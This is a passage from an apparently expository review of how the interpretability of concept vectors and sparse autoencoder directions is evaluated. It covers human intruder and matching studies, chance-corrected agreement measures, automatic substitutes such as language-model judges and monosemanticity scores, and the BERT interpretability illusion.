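For the purest MoCo clusters, accuracy was 99.2% with random pictures and 74.8% with hard negatives. For clusters with a purity between 0.7 and 0.8, it fell from 100% to 63.5%. For the least pure SeLa clusters, it fell from 71.8% to 55.3%, barely better than guessing. Each figure is based on 600 answers, so the drops are far too large to be noise.

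Laina and colleagues think the networks probably divided the pictures too finely, since each had 3,000 clusters for photographs with 1,000 labels. But some of the fine divisions made sense to people. For example, one network separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal, although ImageNet has a single label for each pair. A low score with hard negatives therefore suggests merging two groups, while a high score supports keeping them separate.

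Zhang and colleagues included similar alternatives in their test of ICE. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and matched it to one of five concepts, each shown through five example images. All five concepts came from the same class, so someone looking at a dog's ear might have to choose among ears, eyes, muzzles, legs and grass. Each of the 157 participants saw concepts from only one method, for one of three combinations of classifier and pictures.

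| Classifier and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but better than k-means only for Inception-V3. This supports the view that PCA's directions are hard to interpret, but is much weaker evidence about whether to choose NMF or k-means. To make sure the highlighted concept was present, Zhang and colleagues took each test image from the 10% that activated the concept most, so the results apply only to strong examples.

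Guessing gives 20% on average, but Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which raises the average for the remaining guessers. With 15 questions, a guesser gets three right on average, and about 40% of guessers get fewer than three. Without them, the rest average four right answers, or 27%. PCA's score of 37.8% on ResNet-50 is therefore closer to guessing than the 20% baseline suggests.

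The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy, so asking people whether they understand a concept can't replace testing whether they can recognise it. In the group that saw PCA's concepts for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, average confidence was 78.3%, about the same as in the NMF group, which was right almost twice as often.

Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar test to compare HU-MCD with MCD and ACE. Their 41 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, with ten examples for each concept. Each participant answered five questions per method, for a total of 205 answers per method. Participants were right 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. The guessing level is less clear than in the previous study, because people could select up to three concepts or none. The paper gives 20% for random choice, which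 assumes a single selection, but someone who always selects three at random will include the right one 60% of the time.

ACE scored 42.9% on matching, far below the 99% it reached on intruders. The classifiers and examples were different, so not all of the gap comes from the task, but matching is much harder. A person can find an intruder just by noticing that one image is unlike the others, whereas matching a region requires them to work out what distinguishes each of five concepts. If two concepts overlap, people can choose the wrong one even when both are coherent.

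Participants marked 50.3% of MCD's concepts as recognisable, slightly more than the 45.7% for ACE, but matched them less accurately than ACE's. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the others in the same question, MCD's share fell to 38.4%. HU-MCD's share fell less, from 67.1% to 61.0%.

In the largest of the three matching studies, Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT. They asked 217 people, mostly university students, to match an image to one of three groups of five images, with 20 questions for each method. They excluded one person who did worse than guessing. Participants got one point for selecting only the right group, and half a point for selecting two groups that included it. Someone who guesses averages a third of a point per question whether they select one group or two, because selecting two doubles the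 chance of including the right group but halves the points.

Participants scored 94.9% with ABC and 69.3% with CRAFT. Machine learning experts did no better than the other participants. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that CRAFT's random crops produced confusing examples, and that its default of ten concepts per class led to overlap between them. ABC drops incoherent concepts and merges similar ones before anyone sees them, which removes the hardest choices from the test. Applying the same filter to CRAFT's concepts could have separated the effect of filtering from the effect of cutting the pictures differently.

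To compare tests with different guessing levels, we can apply the same correction as for completeness, subtracting the guessing level from the accuracy and dividing the result by 1 minus the guessing level. A score of 0 then means people did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they made no mistakes.

| Test and concepts | Source of the wrong answers | Guessing | Accuracy | Corrected |
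|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, ACE | Another concept | 17% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Intruder, singular vectors | Another concept | 20% | 88% | 0.85 |
| Two pictures, purest MoCo clusters | Any other cluster | 50% | 99.2% | 0.98 |
| Two pictures, purest MoCo clusters | Most similar cluster | 50% | 74.8% | 0.50 |
| Matching, NMF (ResNet-50, ImageNet) | Same class | 20% | 74.4% | 0.68 |
| Matching, HU-MCD | Same class | 20% | 70.2% | 0.63 |
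| Matching, ACE | Same class | 20% | 42.9% | 0.29 |
| Matching, ABC | Same class | 33% | 94.9% | 0.92 |
| Matching, CRAFT | Same class | 33% | 69.3% | 0.54 |

The tests still differ in difficulty after we correct for guessing, because a hard negative remains hard. It is therefore safest to compare methods only within one study. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two MoCo rows, which differ only in the source of the wrong picture.

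### Predicting what the classifier will do

Garg and colleagues asked people to work out the language model's prediction from a visualisation of a concept. People were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's concepts and 54% with those from a clustering method. They also agreed with one another more often with CLVQ-VAE's concepts.

The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the number of classes. With two equally common classes, such as positive and negative reviews, guessing would get 50%, so 54% is hardly better. With four, such as news topics, guessing would get only 25%.

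This kind of test measures whether the concept helps someone predict the model's output, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation. But a person may succeed without having identified the concept. Someone who sees a word cloud containing "worst" and "awful" can predict a negative classification, whether the vector represents insults, complaints about acting or unhappy endings. Conversely, a concept such as the plot of a film might be clear to everyone and still not help them predict the output.

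### Naming a concept without help

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether people could say what a concept is, which none of the tests of photographs so far requires. They first showed 30 people two sets of four segments, one from a concept and one chosen at random from images of the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. Participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The participants then had to describe their choice in one word.

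On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Whether this counts as disagreement depends on what the analyst wants to know. Treating all four words as the same answer raises agreement on this concept from 63% to 90%. But faces and whole people are different concepts, and we can't tell from the descriptions which one the vector represents.

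The 56% agreement is also hard to interpret without a baseline. People who see random segments of police vans might all write "car", so some agreement comes from the class rather than the concept. The natural baseline would be how often people agree on a word for the random sets, but participants named only the set they had chosen.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement without having to decide which words are synonyms. They converted each one- or two-word description into a vector with GloVe, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of participants. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the averages were 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for k-means and 0.52 for PCA, and these differences were not statistically significant. The methods differed clearly only on the birds, where the averages were 0.70 for both NMF and k-means and 0.59 for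 PCA.

A weakness of this measure is that opposites such as "left" and "right" can score as similar, because they occur in much the same contexts. The scores also have no obvious zero point, since any two words for parts of a dog will be fairly close.

As a baseline, Grobrügge and colleagues also compared descriptions of different concepts from the same class. With HU-MCD, the average similarity was 0.49 for descriptions of the same concept and 0.28 for descriptions of different ones. With MCD, the figures were 0.41 and 0.38. The baseline shows that participants' descriptions barely distinguished between MCD's concepts, even though its same-concept score was fairly close to HU-MCD's. Participants described only the concepts they had marked as recognisable, so these figures leave out the ones they found most confusing.

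### Agreeing with a label that someone else supplies

A researcher can supply a name for a concept and ask people whether it fits, instead of asking them to name it. Graziani and colleagues asked participants whether they accepted labels that other participants had written, and more than 91% did on every question. Agreement was lowest for concepts from dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they were looking at. O'Mahony and colleagues asked their eight participants about labels for four concepts, and 31 of the 32 answers accepted the label. The exception came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

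These figures are much higher than the 56% for naming, but the tasks are not comparable. To name a concept, a person has to come up with a word and choose how specific to be, and the answer counts as agreement only if others make the same choices. To accept a label, they only have to find it reasonable. For example, "curvy" and "sinusoidal" might both fit the same pictures. One person could accept either label, but two people asked to name the concept might choose different words and be counted as disagreeing.

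A supplied label also influences what people look for. Someone who sees no pattern in ten pictures may find one after reading "curvy", and may overlook two pictures that don't fit. Broad labels are particularly hard to reject, since "animal" is true of almost every picture in a collection of animal photographs. Zhang and colleagues chose free descriptions over a list of labels because a participant who is unsure can still pick the closest label on a list, which can make a concept look more interpretable than it is. The students in the shapes study had to choose from such a list even if the neighbours had nothing in common.

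### Percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa

"Percentage agreement" can mean at least two things. Yeh et al. and Ghorbani et al. report the share of people who gave the most common answer. Another measure is the share of all possible pairs in which both people gave the same answer. In the example with 19 votes for "person" and eight for "face", the first measure is 63%. The second is 46% if the other three people all gave different words.

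The first measure also inflates the scores of small groups, because each person's own vote helps decide the most common answer. As calculated earlier, eight people guessing among 15 shapes would score 26%. Any two guessers would agree only one time in 15, or 7%, however many people take part.

Fleiss' kappa starts from the agreement between pairs and corrects it for chance. If P is the average share of pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share we would expect by chance, then

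κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

To find Pₑ, we square each possible answer's share of all the answers given and add up the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means people agree only as often as they would if they drew their answers at random with the same overall frequencies.

Suppose five people judge four sets of neighbours. In one version of the test they say whether a supplied label fits, and in the other they name the concept. There are ten pairs of people for each set.

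| Set of neighbours | Does the supplied label fit? | What is the concept? | Pairs that agree, in either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 yes | 5 "grass" | 10 of 10 |
| B | 5 yes | 5 "face" | 10 of 10 |
| C | 5 yes | 5 "sky" | 10 of 10 |
| D | 4 yes, 1 no | 4 "ear", 1 "face" | 6 of 10 |

In both versions, P is 36/40 = 0.9. With the supplied labels, 95% of all answers are "yes", so Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905)/0.095 = −0.05, which is no better than chance. With the names, people choose different names for different concepts, in shares of 0.25, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, so Pₑ is 0.255 and kappa is 0.645/0.745 = 0.87, which is well above chance.

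The same calculation for O'Mahony and colleagues' supplied labels gives a kappa of −0.03, despite the 97% acceptance. This doesn't show that the labels were bad, because careful judges would also accept almost every label if all of them were good. Kappa then wouldn't distinguish these judges from people who accept anything. Changing the test would fix this, for instance by giving half of the concepts a label that belongs to a different one. Careful judges would then reject about half of the labels, and kappa would rise towards 1.

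Before calculating kappa, someone has to sort free descriptions into categories, which again raises the question of whether "person" and "face" are the same answer. Kappa also measures only agreement. If all eight judges in the shapes study chose shape 7 for one vector and shape 2 for another, kappa would be 1 even though shape 7 is irrelevant.

Laina and colleagues report both accuracy and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar coefficient that is also 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For MoCo clusters with a purity between 0.7 and 0.8, alpha fell from 1.00 with random pictures to 0.21 with hard negatives. With hard negatives, people couldn't tell which picture belonged on many questions, and they didn't make the same mistakes.

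They also tested labels more strictly by giving people only a cluster's description and asking them to pick the matching picture from two, rather than asking whether the description fit the cluster. With descriptions of the purest SeLa clusters, people were right 98.8% of the time, the same as with ten example pictures. For the least pure clusters, people did better with the description (84.2%) than with the examples (71.8%), since a phrase such as "low quality photo" can point out something viewers might not think to look for.

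This measures whether a label is informative enough to use, which a participant's "yes" does not. A broad label can still pass if the wrong picture is very different. For example, "dog" is enough to choose between a beagle and a bus. Testing whether "beagle" is the better label requires a wrong picture that shows another breed.

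## Automatic substitutes for human judges

Some methods produce far more concepts than people can judge. The sparse autoencoders that Chiaburu and colleagues trained on image networks have 12,288 directions each. In their user survey, people needed 25 minutes on average for two directions. At that rate, one person would need 2,560 hours to judge a single autoencoder, and measuring agreement takes several people. Researchers therefore use automatic scores, but someone still has to check that these match human judgement.

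### Scores that need known concepts

Yeh and colleagues knew which shapes each synthetic picture contained, so they could score concept vectors without human judges. They compute the dot product of a vector with each part of a picture, and predict that a given shape is present if the highest value exceeds a threshold. The match between the vector and the shape is the share of pictures for which this prediction is right. They also try the reversed vector and keep the better result. To get the alignment score, they pair each of the five relevant shapes with its best vector and average the five matches.

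Each shape appears in half of the pictures, so a useless vector still matches it about 50% of the time. A method that found three shapes perfectly and missed the other two would score (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for the students' correct answers.

| Method | Alignment score | Students' correct answers out of 5 | Score if each correct answer were a perfect match |
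|---|---|---|---|
| ACE on patches | 0.741 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| K-means | 0.864 | 3.75 | 0.88 |
| PCA | 0.876 | 3.875 | 0.89 |
| Vectors trained on predictions | 0.98 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The alignment score ranks the four methods in the same order as the students did, but two unrelated rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The order of K-means and PCA also depends on a single answer, since the students gave 30 correct answers for one and 31 for the other. The score doesn't track agreement between the students, which was lowest for PCA.

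Photographs rarely come with a list of the right concepts, but in some collections people have outlined many objects, materials and textures. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses a collection with 1,197 labelled concepts. It counts a direction as interpretable if the regions where it is active overlap with the outlines of some concept by more than 0.04, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared eight. Of 448 directions in the classifier ResNet-18, 183 passed with PCA and 372 with NMF, which fits the finding that people recognise NMF's concepts more easily. A direction for something that nobody outlined would probably fail, even if people could easily recognise it.

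### Language models as intruder judges

A language model can take the intruder test in place of a person, and this needs no known concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried it on sparse autoencoders for four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They built each question as follows.

1. Sort the texts that activate a direction by how strongly they do so, and divide them into ten equal groups, called deciles.
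2. Choose one decile at random and draw four texts from it, each 32 tokens long.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other directions but not this one.
4. Highlight the activating tokens in the four texts and about as many random tokens in the intruder.
5. Ask the judge which text is the intruder.

A direction's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles. Random guessing would score 20%. The test is harder than one that uses only a concept's nearest neighbours, because most questions use weaker examples.

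Across 56 directions, people found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the directions and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, answered questions about the same directions. The rank correlation between its accuracy and people's was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model mostly scored lower than people, so its scores are better for ranking directions than for estimating how many of them people could understand.

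The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew the purpose of the test. They could also become familiar with a direction over several questions, although they mixed the order of the questions to limit this. They answered only 10 to 20 questions per direction on average. An accuracy of 65% on 15 questions has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and this noise probably makes the correlation look lower than it is. On a set of 40 directions with three to five questions each, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs.

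The choice of model matters too. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, and its correlation with people was 0.64. Paulo and Belrose consider it good news that the language models scored below people, because it suggests that the models weren't using convoluted patterns that people can't see. A judge that was better than people at the test would make a direction seem more understandable to people than it is, and the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

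Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a direction keeps its meaning as activation weakens. In this version, all five texts activate the direction, but one comes from a different activation decile. If the direction only marked whether one concept was present, the judge could only guess. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B found the text from the lowest decile among four from the highest, so weak examples often look different. When asked to find a strong example among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example is the clearest case of the concept, so one of the weak ones looks out of place.

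### Cheaper scores from embeddings

Asking a large language model dozens of questions about each direction takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and Belrose also tried an embedding model with only 22 million parameters. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Example embedding scoring takes a new text's average cosine similarity to texts that activate the direction and subtracts its average similarity to texts that don't. The difference should be larger for a new text that activates the direction than for one that doesn't. The final score reflects how often it is, with 0.5 for guessing. Paulo and Belrose also used the score to tell texts in one decile from texts in another. Most of these results were close to 0.5, even for deciles that were far apart, though the highest decile reached 0.64 to 0.70.

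The table compares this with two older scores that use a language model's short description of the direction. In detection, a model uses the description to decide whether a text activates the direction. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens activate it.

| Substitute | Correlation with people's intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as intruder judge | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
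| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 |

These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so Claude's figure differs slightly from the one above. With 56 directions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude and 0.25 to 0.66 for the embedding score, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model captures the text as a whole and largely misses which token activated the direction.

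An older measure embeds the activating words themselves. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) collects the tokens that most activate a direction, along with the nearby words that affect them most. Its readability measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of these words. Li, Jin and colleagues tested it on 200 directions from the language model Pythia-70M, half of them single neurons and half from a sparse autoencoder. Three people rated each direction's readability from 1 to 5.

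The measure's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.70. A score based on GPT-4 reached 0.67 and cost about a dollar per direction. Li and colleagues also measured the similarity of the tokens that a direction makes the model more likely to produce. This similarity had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings of those tokens, compared with 0.12 for the GPT-4 score, which uses only the input. A direction's input and output tokens can differ a lot in readability, so they need separate scores.

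When Li and colleagues compared the same input embeddings by Euclidean distance instead of cosine, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.26. The 0.70 may also partly reflect the mix of directions. Neurons are less readable on average than the other directions, so a measure can do fairly well just by telling the two groups apart.

People can also recognise patterns other than similar words. For example, a direction that activates on the last word of every sentence would have very dissimilar tokens, but a person who read the sentences might notice the rule at once. Li and colleagues recommend their measure for filtering large numbers of concepts and say that more rigorous analysis still needs people.

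### Explaining a direction and predicting its activations

The GPT-4 score follows a procedure OpenAI introduced for language models in 2023. One model describes what activates a direction, and the same model or another then uses the description to predict activations on new text. If the predictions are good, the description must have captured something about what activates the direction. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this autointerpretability score to images by translating images into words.

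1. Find the ten pictures with the highest average score on a direction, and divide each into a 4 × 4 grid of patches.
2. Use a captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in every patch.
3. Give a language model the captions and scores for five of the pictures, and ask it for one sentence on what activates the direction.
4. Give it this sentence and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict a score from 0 to 10 for each patch.
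5. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predicted scores and the real ones.

The language model explained one direction as green vegetation, especially leaves and grass. It predicted scores of 8 or 9 for several patches whose real score was 5, but the correlation was still 0.76, because consistent exaggeration doesn't lower a correlation. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between patches, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so it depends on what the captions describe.

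A low score can occur because the direction is incoherent, the captions leave out what matters, or the language model explains or predicts badly. For example, a direction might represent a subtle colour cast that is obvious in the pictures but missing from every caption. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that having several possible causes makes low scores hard to interpret.

They compared the score with people in a survey about two directions, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants looked at five pictures with the patch scores printed on them and described the concept. They then marked each patch in ten more pictures as low, medium or high. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions. The correlation between the language model's score for a picture and people's was 0.62 over 14 pictures, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. (In the other six pictures, every real score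 was zero, so a correlation can't be calculated.)

This suggests that pictures people find hard are also hard for the language model. Two directions are far too few to test whether the score ranks directions as people would. The language model predicted the activations better than people did, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. High scores may therefore overstate how well people would understand a direction.

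### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score needs no captions or descriptions. It measures whether the pictures that activate a direction look alike to a separate image network. For n pictures, Chiaburu and colleagues calculate

MS = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different pictures. Here aᵢ is the direction's activation for picture i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' embeddings. A pair counts fully only if both pictures activate the direction strongly.

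Suppose there are five pictures: two of dogs, two of cars and one of a wall. The similarity is 0.9 between the two dogs and between the two cars, and 0.1 for every other pair. A direction that responds fully to the dogs and to nothing else scores 0.9/10 = 0.09. A direction that responds fully to both dogs and cars scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/10 = 0.22, although it mixes two concepts. The formula divides by the total number of pairs, so it gives higher scores to directions that are active more often. Dividing by the total weight Σ aᵢaⱼ instead would give 0.9 for the dog direction and 0.37 for the mixed one.

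This also seems to affect the real results. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three autoencoder designs for each of nine combinations of image network and dataset. On average, the three designs had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their directions active at a time. In all nine combinations, the monosemanticity score was highest for the design with the most active directions and lowest for the one with the fewest.

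### Do the metrics agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven metrics across these 27 autoencoders. Besides the monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores, they measured:

- how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations
- what share of the directions is active
- how similar the two most similar concept vectors are
- how far the vectors lie from the nearest real activation
- how many pairs of concepts ever occur in the same picture

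Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these had the opposite sign from expected. The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric. For example, the autoencoder with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) scored 0.16 on autointerpretability, and the one with the highest autointerpretability score (0.43) scored 0.001 on monosemanticity.

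The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an autoencoder helps. Chiaburu and colleagues used bird photographs to score an autoencoder's directions and the individual numbers of the original activations at four layers. At every layer, the original numbers scored higher on monosemanticity and the autoencoder's directions scored higher on autointerpretability.

They conclude that no single metric is enough to verify that an autoencoder is interpretable. That seems right, but the weak correlations don't prove that the metrics are unrelated. The share of concept pairs that occur together was 1.0 for 23 of the 27 autoencoders, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The comparison also pools different networks and datasets, which affect the scores. The monosemanticity score correlates perfectly with the share of active directions within each combination of network and dataset,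 but at most moderately across all 27 autoencoders. Each data point is also an average over many directions, so the comparison can't show whether two metrics would pick out the same directions within one autoencoder.

### Coherence in models that learn their own concepts

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict only from scores for a set of concepts. Five of the evaluated models learn their concepts without labels, including DN-CBM, which Rao and colleagues built from a sparse autoencoder.

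To measure a concept's semantic coherence, Alshami and colleagues make a heatmap of the pixels that drive the concept in each picture. They embed these pixels with the image network DINOv2 and average the embeddings, weighted by the heatmap. The score is the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors over all pairs of pictures in which the concept is active.

Their visual polysemanticity score uses only the 15 pictures with the highest concept scores. They group the pictures' embeddings into two to six clusters and count the concept as mixed if any of these clusterings separates the embeddings well enough. The table shows both scores for 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

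| Model | Mean semantic coherence | Concepts that split into visual groups |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.349 | 39% |
| CFM | 0.267 | 33% |
| D-CBM | 0.194 | 38% |
| DN-CBM | 0.185 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.160 | 65% |

Alshami and colleagues call the coherence of all five models weak. The two best models, MSAE and CFM, both use an autoencoder that learns concepts at several levels of detail.

A concept's coherence can be low even when its nearest neighbours look alike, because the average includes pictures that barely activate the concept. In a test on bird photographs, DN-CBM used 1,257 concepts, and an average picture activated 615 of them, so each concept was active in about half of the pictures on average. Judging how low 0.16 is would also require the coherence values of random directions.

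Alshami and colleagues asked 45 people to judge how mixed 60 concepts were. The visual polysemanticity score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with these judgements. An older score, which has a model describe each highlighted region in a few words and measures how varied the descriptions are, had a correlation of 0.18. Comparing the two may not be fair, because they probably rest on different numbers of data points. The reported p-values are 0.023 for the larger correlation and 0.002 for the smaller one, but with 60 concepts they would be less than 0.001 and about 0.18. The study didn't include the semantic coherence score, so it is unclear how closely the low values in the table match what people would see.

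## Coherent neighbours that do not reveal a concept

A concept vector gets higher ratings from human judges and higher automatic scores when its nearest neighbours look alike. But networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations, so the samples farthest along almost any direction may come from one small group and look alike. If so, coherent neighbours are only weak evidence that a particular vector stands for a concept.

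### Patterns along random directions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model, without adapting it to any task. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. Each sentence's activation was the 768 numbers that the final layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence.

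They then made sets of ten sentences in three ways. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for one neuron, which is one of the 768 numbers, some contained the sentences with the highest dot products with a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set, such as a shared topic, phrase or length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen them.

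| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. They therefore don't show that the neurons represent concepts, because directions chosen at random produced them too. Comparing the neurons only with random sentences would have led to the conclusion that most neurons represent a concept.

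Neuron 221's top sentences suggested a clear label in each of three collections, but the three labels had nothing in common. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described events such as a wartime pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

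On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, though this figure may be based on only a few neurons. The results for the separate collections add up to 25 sets, so the table seems to count each neuron once per collection.

### A map of sentences

A map on which every sentence is a dot can illustrate how this happens. The Quora questions fill a region in the south, and the Wikipedia sentences fill one in the north. Within each region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The ten easternmost dots in the south might therefore all be questions about songs, and the ten easternmost in the north might all be sentences that begin with dates. Both sets look coherent, even though the direction "east" means neither songs nor dates. Choosing north-east instead would probably lead to other groups of neighbours that look just as coherent.

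BERT's activations do resemble such a map. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which collection most sentences came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept, such as mathematics, could appear on it:

- A local concept is only a village. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction within one region. Mathematics becomes more common towards the east among the Quora questions, but not elsewhere.
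- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Mathematics becomes more common towards the east from any starting point.

The ten easternmost sentences could be about mathematics in all three cases, so looking at them can't tell an analyst which case applies.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 words that were common in all four collections. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23–30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. A trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, and it had the same direction in all four for about 1.6%.

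That share is small, but it is well above what chance would produce. Judging by the rates for each collection, only about 0.06% of pairs would change in the same direction in all four if the collections were unrelated. So BERT does seem to have some global directions. The words involved were mostly ones such as "can", "is" and "that", so many of these directions may concern grammar more than subject matter.

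### The locality score

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to measure whether the patterns in a direction's top sentences arise because those sentences come from one local cluster. They compared the dot products between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space with the dot products between the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets of dot products should be similar.

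To compare them, they sorted each set into a histogram, h₁ and h₂, and calculated

L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i)),

where i runs over the bars of the histogram. If the bars are 0, 2, 5 and 3 in one histogram and 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the other, the smaller values add up to 7 and the larger ones to 13, so L is 0.54. Identical histograms would give 1, and histograms without any overlap would give 0.

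The average locality score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a statistically significant difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. The difference supports their conclusion, but both averages are close to 0, so the two sets of dot products hardly overlapped even when people saw a pattern. Even a high score would not rule out a global concept, since sentences at the end of a global direction can also lie close together.

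Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. Different neurons can therefore seem to share a concept because their lists share a few unusual sentences. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10% of questions, so these sentences don't fully explain it.

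People also contribute to it. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40.

### What the earlier user studies left out

ACE's user study compared each concept with random segments, and Yeh and colleagues compared several discovery methods with each other. Neither study showed people the neighbours of random directions, which would have been a harder control.

Suppose people find a pattern in 95% of a method's concepts. If they also find one in 14% of random sets, as with BERT, a handful of concepts and a handful of random sets would usually be enough to show the difference. If they instead find one in 82% of the sets from random directions, a study needs roughly 90 concepts and 90 of those sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

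The objection weakens the agreement scores in Yeh and colleagues' study more than the numbers of correct answers, because a coherent but arbitrary direction would often lead people to choose one of the ten irrelevant shapes.

### Whether the result carries over to trained concept vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a single language model, mainly at its final layer. They looked only informally at two earlier layers and left images to future work. A classifier's activations may be arranged differently. In the last layers, activations tend to group by class, so the neighbours of a random direction might look alike simply because they all belong to the same class, such as rabbits.

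A concept vector trained against a classifier also differs from a random direction. In a layer with 512 numbers per patch, the cosine between a random direction and any given activation is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. Even the closest of a million patches would reach only about 0.2. The vectors that Yeh and colleagues displayed had an average dot product above 0.8 with their neighbours, so they point towards dense groups of patches.

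This is a good answer to the claim that the vectors are no better than random, but it doesn't address the worry about villages. A vector that points at a randomly chosen patch of grass would also have close, coherent neighbours, because other patches of grass lie nearby. Vectors that point at randomly chosen samples are therefore a fairer control than random directions for methods that reward closeness, including the k-means step in ACE.

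Unlike random vectors, Yeh and colleagues' vectors also have to help recover the right labels, which connects them to the classifier. The strength of this constraint depends on the network g, and Kumar and Ahuja object that g can reach high accuracy even from random concepts.

### How the choice of dataset changes the explanation

Explanations that use labelled concepts still depend on the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One method they tested names neurons after the labelled concepts that strongly activate them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection used. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The score for the other collection's concept was usually below the method's threshold, which suggests that most of these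 neurons weren't simply responding to both concepts.

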